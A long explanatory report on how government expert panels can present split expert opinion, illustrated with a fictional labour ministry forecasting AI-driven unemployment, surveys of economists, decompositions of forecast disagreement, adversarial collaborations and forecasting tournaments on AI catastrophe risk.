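Putting the numbers into words can hide the split again. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate research for governments, uses standard terms tied to probabilities. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recommends the approach for AI, as a way to reflect disagreement honestly without forcing a consensus. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "likely" above 66%. The ministry's pooled 31% probability of a rate above 8% would therefore be reported as "unlikely", although one camp thinks such a rate very unlikely and the other thinks it likely. The terms work well if officials apply them to each camp separately.

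Some committees publish named votes. In August 2025, the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee had to vote twice because four members wanted to hold interest rates, four wanted to cut them by a quarter of a point and one wanted a half-point cut. The quarter-point cut then passed by five to four, and the bank published how each member had voted. Outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration vote on drugs simultaneously, then explain their votes in public. In November 2020, they considered whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug seven months later on other grounds, but because the vote was public, anyone could see that it had departed from its advisers' view.

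A vote carries less information than a forecast, since someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure both vote yes. Attaching names to answers can make people defend a position they would otherwise drop. The ministry can get most of the benefit of anonymity by keeping answers private while it collects them and adding names when it publishes. Anonymous dissent, such as "one member felt", is nearly useless to a minister, who can't ask the member for evidence or find out whether they have a conflict of interest.

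A minority report lets dissenters make their case in their own words. It should state how many people signed it. Otherwise, on a panel of 20, one person's objection may look as weighty as the finding of the other 19. The report should also appear beside the main finding, because few ministers read appendices.

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, made the general case for such formats in *Keep it complex* (2010), arguing that expert advice should be "plural and conditional". Plural advice sets out each reasonable interpretation even-handedly, and conditional advice states the assumptions, values and interests behind each one. The ministry's panel might advise that unemployment will probably pass 8% if AI systems can soon do whole jobs, and will probably stay below 5% if they can do only parts of them.

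Stirling's best evidence is a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many reported very narrow uncertainty ranges or none, but results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who reads only one of these studies gets a confident answer that another, equally authoritative study contradicts.

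Officials may object that ministers need a clear line. Civil servants told Stirling that his mapping of advisers' differing views on genetically modified crops would be "absolutely no use", but the minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed it. This is one minister's reaction, as reported by one of the method's designers. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) makes a better case for a single summary. It describes SAGE's task as giving decision makers a clear and accurate summary, and favours publishing the minutes and evidence as the best protection against groupthink. That works when the experts broadly agree, but an accurate summary of a split panel has to report both positions.

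### How international reports on AI handle disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers include Acemoglu and Hinton, so it recruited from more than one camp. Bengio and colleagues put disagreement in the executive summary, where busy readers will find it. On jobs, they report that some economists expect new work to offset losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. They trace this partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. On loss of control, meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control, they trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will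 tend to behave, and where people will deploy it.

Giving reasons in this way is close to what Stirling asks for. But "some" and "others" are vague, and could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for one view on whether loss of control could lead to extinction and four for the other, but these counts do not show how many experts hold each view. On jobs, the economists are partly making different kinds of claims. The pessimists' forecast applies if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, so an economist who doubts that it will could accept their reasoning and still expect modest effects.

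Another criticism, from *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), is that the report's first edition did not explain how its contributors had determined and negotiated which risks to include. The 2026 edition explains its narrower focus on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves subjects such as bias and privacy to other assessments. But experts disagree about which risks matter most, and choosing the scope settles that disagreement before the writing starts. When Ojanen and colleagues asked 22 experts to pick up to three risks, nine chose unfairness and discrimination, and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI.

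The 2024 rules gave the chair, Bengio, the final decision on wording. Members of the international advisory panel who still disagreed could have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. This safeguard matters because Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI. But the rules offered it only to the panel, not to the writers or the senior advisers.

The 40-member panel behind the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. The report's disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, but it does not identify who rejects which points. A government that wants to hear the opposing argument therefore doesn't know whom to ask. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*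 (2025) had proposed notes of dissent, along with a council that could amend the text by a two-thirds majority. If the ministry's panel used that threshold, an amendment would need 14 votes, so the 12 sceptics could not rewrite the finding alone. If the concerned camp had only six seats, the 12 sceptics would have enough votes to do so.

Negotiation over wording can remove a split from a report altogether. In 2019, a group of 52 experts wrote ethics guidelines on AI for the European Commission. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the final version replaced the expressions "red lines" and "non-negotiable" with "concerns" and "tensions". Twenty-three of the experts came from companies and four were specialists in ethics. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the result "a compromise of which I am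 not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world. Compromise is reasonable when a group has to agree on rules, but when its job is to tell a government what experts think, softening the words until everyone can sign them removes the information the government asked for. A chair can prevent this by having each camp draft its own position and letting the other camp correct facts but not change the argument.

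### The ministry's finding, written badly and well

A chair who wanted everyone's signature might produce this:

> Experts expect unemployment to reach around 7.5% by 2030, although estimates vary and considerable uncertainty remains. Some members emphasised that the effects could be larger, while others noted that labour markets have adapted to new technologies before. The panel agreed that monitoring should continue.

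Nobody on the panel expects 7.5%. "Estimates vary" suggests a single spread of opinion around that figure, and because 7.5% is below 8%, the minister may conclude that the job centres will cope. The panel could agree on monitoring only because it commits nobody to anything. A better version is longer, but still takes less than two minutes to read:

> The ministry asked 20 experts what the average unemployment rate will be in 2030, according to the national labour-force survey. It is 4% now. Nobody's central forecast was between 5% and 10%. Twelve experts expect about 4.5% and, on average, see a 5% chance that the rate will pass 8%, the level at which job centres run out of capacity. They think firms will need many years to reorganise around AI, and that most people who lose work will find other jobs. The other eight expect about 12% and, on average, see a 70% chance that the rate will pass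 8%. They think AI will soon do whole jobs, including most of the new jobs that might otherwise employ the people it displaces. The ministry reserved eight seats for this second group to hear its case in full. In a wider survey, 20 of 200 specialists shared its view. Neither the group's share of the panel nor its share of the survey is the probability that it is right. No expert changed sides after discussion. If the chance of passing 8% were 30%, 17 of the 20 would have the state pay for extra job-centre capacity now. The other three explain their objections in signed notes below. The annex gives every expert's name, employer, financial interests, answers in both rounds and reasons.

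## Finding out where the disagreement lies

The ministry has both camps' forecasts and reasons, but it doesn't yet know how much of the gap each reason explains. Any forecast of AI's economic impact depends on how capable the forecaster expects AI to become and what they expect AI that capable to do to the economy. Experts who disagree about either can end up with very different forecasts.

A conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens, separates them. The ministry describes a level of AI capability and asks each expert for three numbers: the probability p that AI reaches it by a given date, the outcome they expect if it does, and the outcome they expect if it doesn't. These should add up to the expert's overall forecast:

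overall forecast = p × (outcome if it does) + (1 − p) × (outcome if it doesn't)

If an expert's numbers don't agree, an official asks the expert which one is wrong. The formula for checking them works for averages but not for medians. If an expert gives an 80% chance of 2% growth and a 20% chance of 3%, the average is 2.2% and the median is 2%, so the form must specify which one to enter.

### One gap, two explanations

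Suppose two experts forecast a country's annual economic growth.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Expert 2 | 60% | 7% | 2% | 5.0% |

The two forecasts are 2.8 points apart. To see how much each belief contributes, an analyst can start from Expert 1's numbers and swap in Expert 2's one at a time. Changing the probability to 60% raises the forecast from 2.2% to 2.6%, and then changing growth to 7% raises it to 5.0%, so capability accounts for 0.4 points of the gap and effects for 2.4. But if the analyst changes growth first, the forecast rises from 2.2% to 3.0%, and changing the probability then adds 2.0 points, so capability accounts for most of the gap.

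Both orders are valid. Rapid progress matters more to someone who expects it to have large effects, so 1.6 of the 2.8 points appear only when both beliefs change together. Averaging the two orders, which economists call a Shapley decomposition, splits those 1.6 points equally and gives totals of 1.2 points for capability and 1.6 for effects. The order determines which belief appears to explain more of the gap, so an official should ask for both.

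Settling the capability question might not bring the two experts closer to agreement. If rapid progress doesn't happen, both expect 2%. If it does, one expects 3% and the other 7%, and the gap between them grows from 2.8 percentage points to 4.

### The 2026 survey of economists

The most thorough use of conditional forecasts on AI and the economy is the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished, and the researchers later excluded some of them. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often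 European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, which changed the main results little.

Everyone gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that took years takes months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but it didn't have to be in use, so the capability question didn't depend on how quickly people adopt AI.

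Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows each group's median forecasts of annual growth, averaged over the five years before each date, and of the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Growth, 2030: overall | Growth, 2030: if rapid | Growth, 2050: overall | Growth, 2050: if rapid | Participation, 2050: overall | Participation, 2050: if rapid |
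|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists expected capable AI but a fairly ordinary economy. They wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that populations are ageing, and that power plants and data centres are slow to build. Their growth forecast is still above most official forecasts, which are around 2%. They were much less sure about the rapid scenario, where their median range for growth by 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

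Economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5% overall and 6% in the rapid scenario, below the 8% at which the fictional ministry's job centres run out of capacity. They expected larger changes in labour force participation, which they put at 59.2% in 2050 in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Among about 270 million American adults, the difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the figure isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect. The same caution applies to any conditional forecast.

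The survey also asked about six policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported paying for displaced workers to retrain, 62.3% more generous unemployment insurance, 37.4% a basic income of $1,000 a month, and 13.7% a guaranteed federal job. Among the public, 57.1% supported the job guarantee. The two groups' growth forecasts are nearly identical, so they can't explain this 43-point difference. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, yet the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 56.8% of them opposed it. The difference must come from values, or from beliefs about costs that forecasts of growth and participation don't capture. The researchers asked about support without specifying a scenario, so the results don't show how many opponents of a basic income would want one if progress were rapid. A ministry should ask about support under each scenario.

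### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Experts can give different answers because they disagree, or because each is unsure and their guesses differ. The institute used a variance decomposition to separate these causes. If a computer repeatedly drew a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's own range for that scenario, the results would vary for four reasons. The method measures how much each reason contributes to the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

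Suppose Experts 1 and 2 are each unsure about growth within a scenario, with a standard deviation of one point. That uncertainty contributes 1² = 1.0 to the variance. Expert 2 gave the rapid scenario three times the probability that Expert 1 did, so Expert 2's growth forecast for that scenario gets three times the weight. Expert 1 forecasts 3% and Expert 2 forecasts 7%, which makes the pooled forecast 6% and the weighted variance around it 3.0. The pooled chance of rapid progress is 40%, so disagreement about effects contributes 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2.

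The pooled forecasts for the two scenarios, 6% and 2%, are 4 points apart, which is 16 when squared. Each expert's uncertainty about which scenario will happen contributes 16 times the average of 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.4, or 3.2. Finally, the two experts are each 20 points from the pooled 40%, so disagreement about capability contributes 16 × 0.2² = 0.64. The total is 6.04.

| Source of variance | Experts 1 and 2 | Economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 |
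|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 17% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario (effects) | 20% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 53% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress (capability) | 11% | 0.3% |

The surveyed economists disagreed far more about AI's effects than about its capability. The institute ran the same calculation on growth, participation, household income, unemployment and wealth inequality, each for 2030 and 2050. Disagreement about capability never explained more than 0.5% of the variance in economists' forecasts.

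Economists do disagree about capability. A quarter of them put the chance of the slow scenario below 17%, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. This disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts because, on average, they don't expect growth to differ much between scenarios. The published shares imply that their pooled growth forecast for the rapid scenario is only about one percentage point higher than for the other two scenarios combined. If the difference were four points, the same disagreement would add 16 times as much variance to the growth forecasts.

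The 78.7% figure is also a reason not to treat these economists as a split panel. Half of their overall forecasts for 2030 were between 2% and 3%, and most of the variance comes from the wide range each economist gave. Forecasts of participation in 2050 look more divided, with disagreement about effects accounting for 39.7% of the variance among economists and 61.7% among AI experts.

One weakness of the calculation is that the researchers collected ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress therefore appear to disagree about effects. But the median forecasts for those two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, so even if half the economists were certain of slow progress and half were certain of moderate progress, the difference would account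 for only about 4% of the variance, and the 16.1% would fall to about 12%.

A more serious worry is that two people can both say "rapid" and have different AI systems in mind. The institute concedes that some disagreement about capability could therefore look like disagreement about effects. It thinks the problem is small because most people who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the forecasts. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating, but it also cuts off the forecasts of 15% or 30% that make the public dispute so wide.

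### The case that capability drives the split

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 after collecting published forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes his chart, which separates "AI Insiders" from "Economists and Institutionalists". Almost all the economists expect growth below 3% a year, while the insiders expect much more, up to 30%. Cunningham thinks both groups accept much the same economics, but the insiders are forecasting for a world with far better AI.

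A later Anthropic study, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), gives this view some support. It compared US adults with the company's own staff. By 2030, 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery. Over half of the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how much AI will be able to do, rather than about how that would affect the labour market.

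The study summarized in Korean as *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026. The researchers put each person's answers about capability, adoption, autonomy, time savings and re-employment into Korinek and colleagues' economic model. The median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. Those beliefs partly reflect experience, since 59% of staff say that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of adults who use it at work.

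The 5.4% and 17.1% figures come from applying the same model to everyone's inputs, and nobody stated either as a forecast. A respondent who thinks power shortages will hold back growth cannot enter that view, so the method leaves out some of the disagreement about effects. The samples are also far from neutral. The adults belonged to an online panel that people choose to join, and the staff work for a company that sells AI, though the study treats the staff's answers as personal views, not company forecasts.

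### Why the studies conflict

Both surveys included members of the public, so their answers can be compared. Asked directly, the institute's public sample expected growth of 2.4% a year up to 2030. The answers from Anthropic's public sample implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and 5.6% in a second round in September. The two figures don't cover quite the same period, but that can hardly explain a difference this large. More likely, people imply a bigger economic change when they answer questions about AI one step at a time than they predict when they are shown a chart of past growth and asked for a number. The institute suspects that its respondents stayed too close to the historical data on their screens.

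Who was in the sample matters just as much. The institute's 0.3% describes differences among economists, whose views on capability affect their growth forecasts only slightly. Sacher and colleagues compare two groups that are very far apart on capability, so both results can be right. Neither study directly tests Cunningham's claim, which is about economists and AI insiders. The institute's AI experts come closest to those insiders, but their overall forecast for 2030 was 2.5%, the same as the economists', so they are not the people on Cunningham's chart.

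The studies also sort beliefs differently. Suppose two people agree on which tasks AI will be able to do, but one thinks it will halve the time those tasks take and the other thinks it will cut the time by three-quarters. In the institute's survey, this would count as a disagreement about effects. Sacher and colleagues treat time savings as a separate question, and read the staff's higher figures as a sign of different experience with AI's abilities.

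Other evidence supports the institute's view. In February 2026, members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economics survey's respondents had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts. An earlier summary, *Introducing LEAP*, put the average expert's probability of rapid progress at 23%, though a reader argued that it had misreported the answers to that question. If forecasters who expect faster AI progress don't also expect more growth, doubts about AI capability can't be the main reason their growth estimates are low.

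On balance, there is good evidence that economists disagree mostly about AI's effects. Between economists and AI insiders, disagreements about capability and effects probably both matter. Somebody should test how much each matters by giving the institute's scenarios to the people who publicly forecast growth of 10% or more. If Amodei's 10–15% assumes roughly the rapid scenario, he and the economists, who forecast 3.3%, disagree about effects. If he is assuming much more capable AI, they may disagree mainly about capability.

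### One formula with different inputs

Sometimes experts publish their assumptions, so an official can locate the disagreement without a survey. Acemoglu forecasts AI's effect on total factor productivity by multiplying four inputs, and Aghion and Bunel multiply the same four. The MIT Stone Center sets the two versions side by side. The last column uses logarithms to divide the gap between the two results among the inputs.

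| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of the value of the affected tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

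The formula only multiplies its inputs, so the order in which an analyst swaps them doesn't change the ratios, and there is no need to average over orders. The tenfold gap comes from three moderately different assumptions that compound. The share of tasks AI can affect is close to a capability question, and the share worth automating is an effects question. The cost saving could count as either, so capability explains between 47% and 64% of the gap. If the two sides agreed only on the first row, their results would still differ by a factor of 3.4.

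The results at either end of the range look less unusual beside the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which the centre converts to annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points. Acemoglu's figure is 0.07 points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68. The comparison is approximate because the inputs are defined slightly differently.

The formula counts savings on work that people already do but leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Aghion and Bunel think the productivity gains will probably be temporary unless that happens. A ministry could therefore narrow its experts' disagreement on all four inputs and still get an incomplete answer. The same problem could arise with Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an online tool that lets anyone enter their expectations of AI and see the economy they imply. The tool would be an easy way to get 20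 panelists to state their inputs, as long as they can also say what they think its model gets wrong.

### Starting beliefs and values

Knowing which question divides two experts doesn't explain why they stay divided. Asterisk suggests that the evidence about AI is weak, so people rely on beliefs they already held, formed from a lifetime of evidence about other things. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and AI experts gave a 25% chance. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the superforecasters moved to 2.5% and the experts stayed at 25%.

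This needn't be stubbornness. Suppose both groups see a result that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The result doubles the odds for each group, so the 5% becomes 9.5% and the 25% becomes 40%. Both groups have updated correctly, but the gap has grown from 20 points to about 30. Moving someone from 5% to 40% takes evidence nearly 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Few studies of AI in today's workplaces provide evidence that strong.

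Values explained little of the disagreement about jobs in the podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed. But the job guarantee results suggest that values or unstated beliefs may matter more on the question of what a government should do. An official therefore can't assume that a panel that agrees on the forecast would also agree on the policy.

### Using the diagnosis

The labour ministry now goes back to its panel with a conditional question: will AI systems be able to do most whole office jobs as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030? The average answers for each camp follow.

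| | Chance that AI can | Unemployment if it can | Unemployment if it can't | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical camp | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Concerned camp | 80% | 14% | 4% | 12% |

Averaging the two orders attributes 3.3 of the 7.5 points between the camps to capability and 4.2 to effects. The shares are close, so the ministry could be tempted to start with capability because it is easier to study. Officials can test AI systems on a sample of real work from call centres and accounts departments and have an answer in months.

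The more important question is which answers would change the decision. If AI can't do whole jobs, both camps expect 4% and the job centres need no extra capacity. If it can, the sceptics expect 6%, still under the 8% limit, and the concerned camp expects 14%, far over it. A negative test result would therefore end the argument, but a positive one would leave the minister with the same choice and widen the gap between the camps from 7.5 points to 8. The capability tests are worth running, but the ministry shouldn't rely on them alone.

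The harder questions are how quickly firms reorganise once AI can do their workers' jobs, and how many of the workers they lay off have a new job a year later. The ministry can start by following workers at the firms that adopted AI earliest. Neither camp is likely to accept the results if the other designed the study. The sceptics will say that the first firms to adopt are unusual, and the concerned camp will say that today's AI is too weak to reveal much. Before the data come in, each side has to help decide which firms to follow and what result would count against its own forecast.

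## Bringing the two sides together: adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project between people with opposing views, who agree in advance on the terms, the tests and the report. The labour ministry needs one for its study of laid-off workers.

Researchers who disagree usually argue in print rather than work together. One team publishes a finding, a critic publishes a comment, and the team publishes a reply. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted a better way to settle disputes, and Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, credits him with the idea of adversarial collaboration. The practice is older than the name, since Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether workers perform better when they help set their own goals, published experiments they had designed together in 1988.

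The best-known early case is a 2001 paper by Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman. Kahneman had shown that people who read a description of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake came largely from the wording and would go away if people estimated how many of 100 such women fit each description. He and Kahneman agreed on experiments, with Mellers as umpire. People made the mistake with some wordings but not with others, and the two men still interpreted the results differently.

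### The protocol

The ministry can use the same protocol to study workers at the firms that adopted AI earliest. It starts by recruiting two or three members of each camp who can tolerate being contradicted. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, collected advice from 29 people who had taken part in 13 such projects, and "choose your adversary carefully" was among the most common suggestions. They also recommend mixing senior and junior people. Senior members make sure that the project represents their camp's ideas fairly, and junior members, who are less invested in a theory, can often break a deadlock.

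Each side then restates the other's view until the other accepts the summary. A sceptic might write that the concerned experts expect AI to take every job. The concerned experts would reply that they expect it to take most office jobs by 2030, along with most of the new office jobs that might have replaced them. This takes an afternoon, and it can reveal a disagreement over wording before anyone pays for data.

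Next, the camps agree on a test and on what each result would mean. Suppose both accept that the important number is the share of laid-off workers who have a new job a year later. The sceptics predict 80% and the concerned camp predicts 40%. They decide to follow 400 people who lost jobs in call centres and accounts departments after AI took over the work. The result should fall within about five points of the true share, close enough to tell 80% from 40%. The camps agree that a result above 70% will count against the concerned camp, one below 50% against the sceptics, and anything in between against neither. The sceptics, who expect 6% unemployment if AI can do whole jobs, write down that a result below 50% would raise their forecast to 9%. Job centres run out of capacity at 8%, so the minister knows in advance that this result would matter.

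The two sides also need an umpire they both trust, preferably before they start arguing about tests. The three umpires who answered Isch and colleagues' questions paused heated meetings, moved the two sides into separate email threads, and held busy people to deadlines. One chose not to know which experimental condition was which while she analysed the data and wrote up the results.

Finally, the camps run the test and publish one report, in which each side explains what it still disputes. They should promise at the start to publish no matter which side the results favour. Isch and colleagues found one project whose members gave up on a joint paper and published separately.

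### What happened when the adversaries could run a test

The collaboration on income and happiness went well. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income and then levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy 20% of people, for whom it stops rising at about $100,000. It rises steadily for people in the middle, and for the happiest it rises faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, and Killingsworth had not expected an unhappy minority to follow a different pattern.

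Adversaries can agree on a finding that is wrong. In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) objected that the joint paper treats a pattern across people as an effect of money. If the unhappiest fifth of people on $200,000 are no happier than the unhappiest fifth on $100,000, that doesn't show what a raise would do for one unhappy person, who might differ from richer people in other ways or might not stay in the unhappiest fifth. The adversaries had no reason to challenge an assumption they shared, so a ministry should have somebody from outside both camps review the joint report.

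Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right...*, addressed an older dispute among psychologists. Some think conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals, some think both sides are equally rigid, and some think people at the political extremes are the most rigid. The adversaries listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used, rated each one independently, and then met to eliminate any that one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A moderator who had no part in the design then analysed two studies with 6,181 participants in all.

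All the differences were tiny. A randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51 times in 100. Extremists on both sides were also slightly more rigid than moderates. Bowes and colleagues concluded that strong general claims about ideology and rigidity are probably unwarranted.

The ministry could copy Bowes and colleagues' elimination procedure when its camps argue about how to measure AI's effect on jobs. The researchers left open how large a difference would matter, since any cut-off would have been arbitrary. The ministry should set that threshold before the results arrive, or each camp will choose one that suits it.

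Tests sometimes fail to settle a dispute. The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness on 256 people and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that the brain broadcasts conscious information widely, predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared. The researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation, and mostly did not find the burst. The leading proponents of each theory did not abandon it.

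*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another collaboration on consciousness, explains how this can happen. The adversaries look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction. But if the theories are about rather different things, some will need extra assumptions to predict anything, and the experiment may test a side issue. Proponents can then drop the extra assumption and keep the theory. The ministry's camps face the same temptation. If the sceptics lose the test on laid-off workers, they can say that call centres were always a special case, unless they have already agreed in writing that call centres are a fair test.

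The most encouraging recent case is *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). People who look at a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the minority in the display is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted each side's claims from the debate, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined. In two experiments, people did overestimate more when the minority was also one where they lived, and the two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study did not compare the method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the AI's contribution to the convergence is unknown.

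Participants rarely report that one side won the other over. Of the 29 people who answered Isch and colleagues, about ten said that someone's beliefs had changed, seven said that nobody's had, and twelve said it was complicated. Five complained that their adversary hadn't moved far enough given the evidence, and nobody said that the results favoured the other side. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances. The respondents had all finished or nearly finished a project, and nobody who had abandoned one replied, so the method's average record is probably worse than these answers suggest.

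### Two attempts on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried twice to bring the camps together on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the accuracy results discussed earlier, also tested whether participants could persuade each other. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments about threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded people for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say, which is hard without understanding that group's arguments.

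*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

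Critics gave three reasons for the tournament's outcome: participants had dozens of other questions to answer, some of the "AI experts" knew little about the arguments for extinction, and discussion tailed off. So the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%, were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

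Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the online forum when people became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

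The participants estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

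The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 points to 19.9, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group. Events outside the discussion seem to explain part of it. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the public and political reaction to AI that spring, when GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to respond. One of the three cut a forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now looked more achievable. Of the other three who lowered theirs, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

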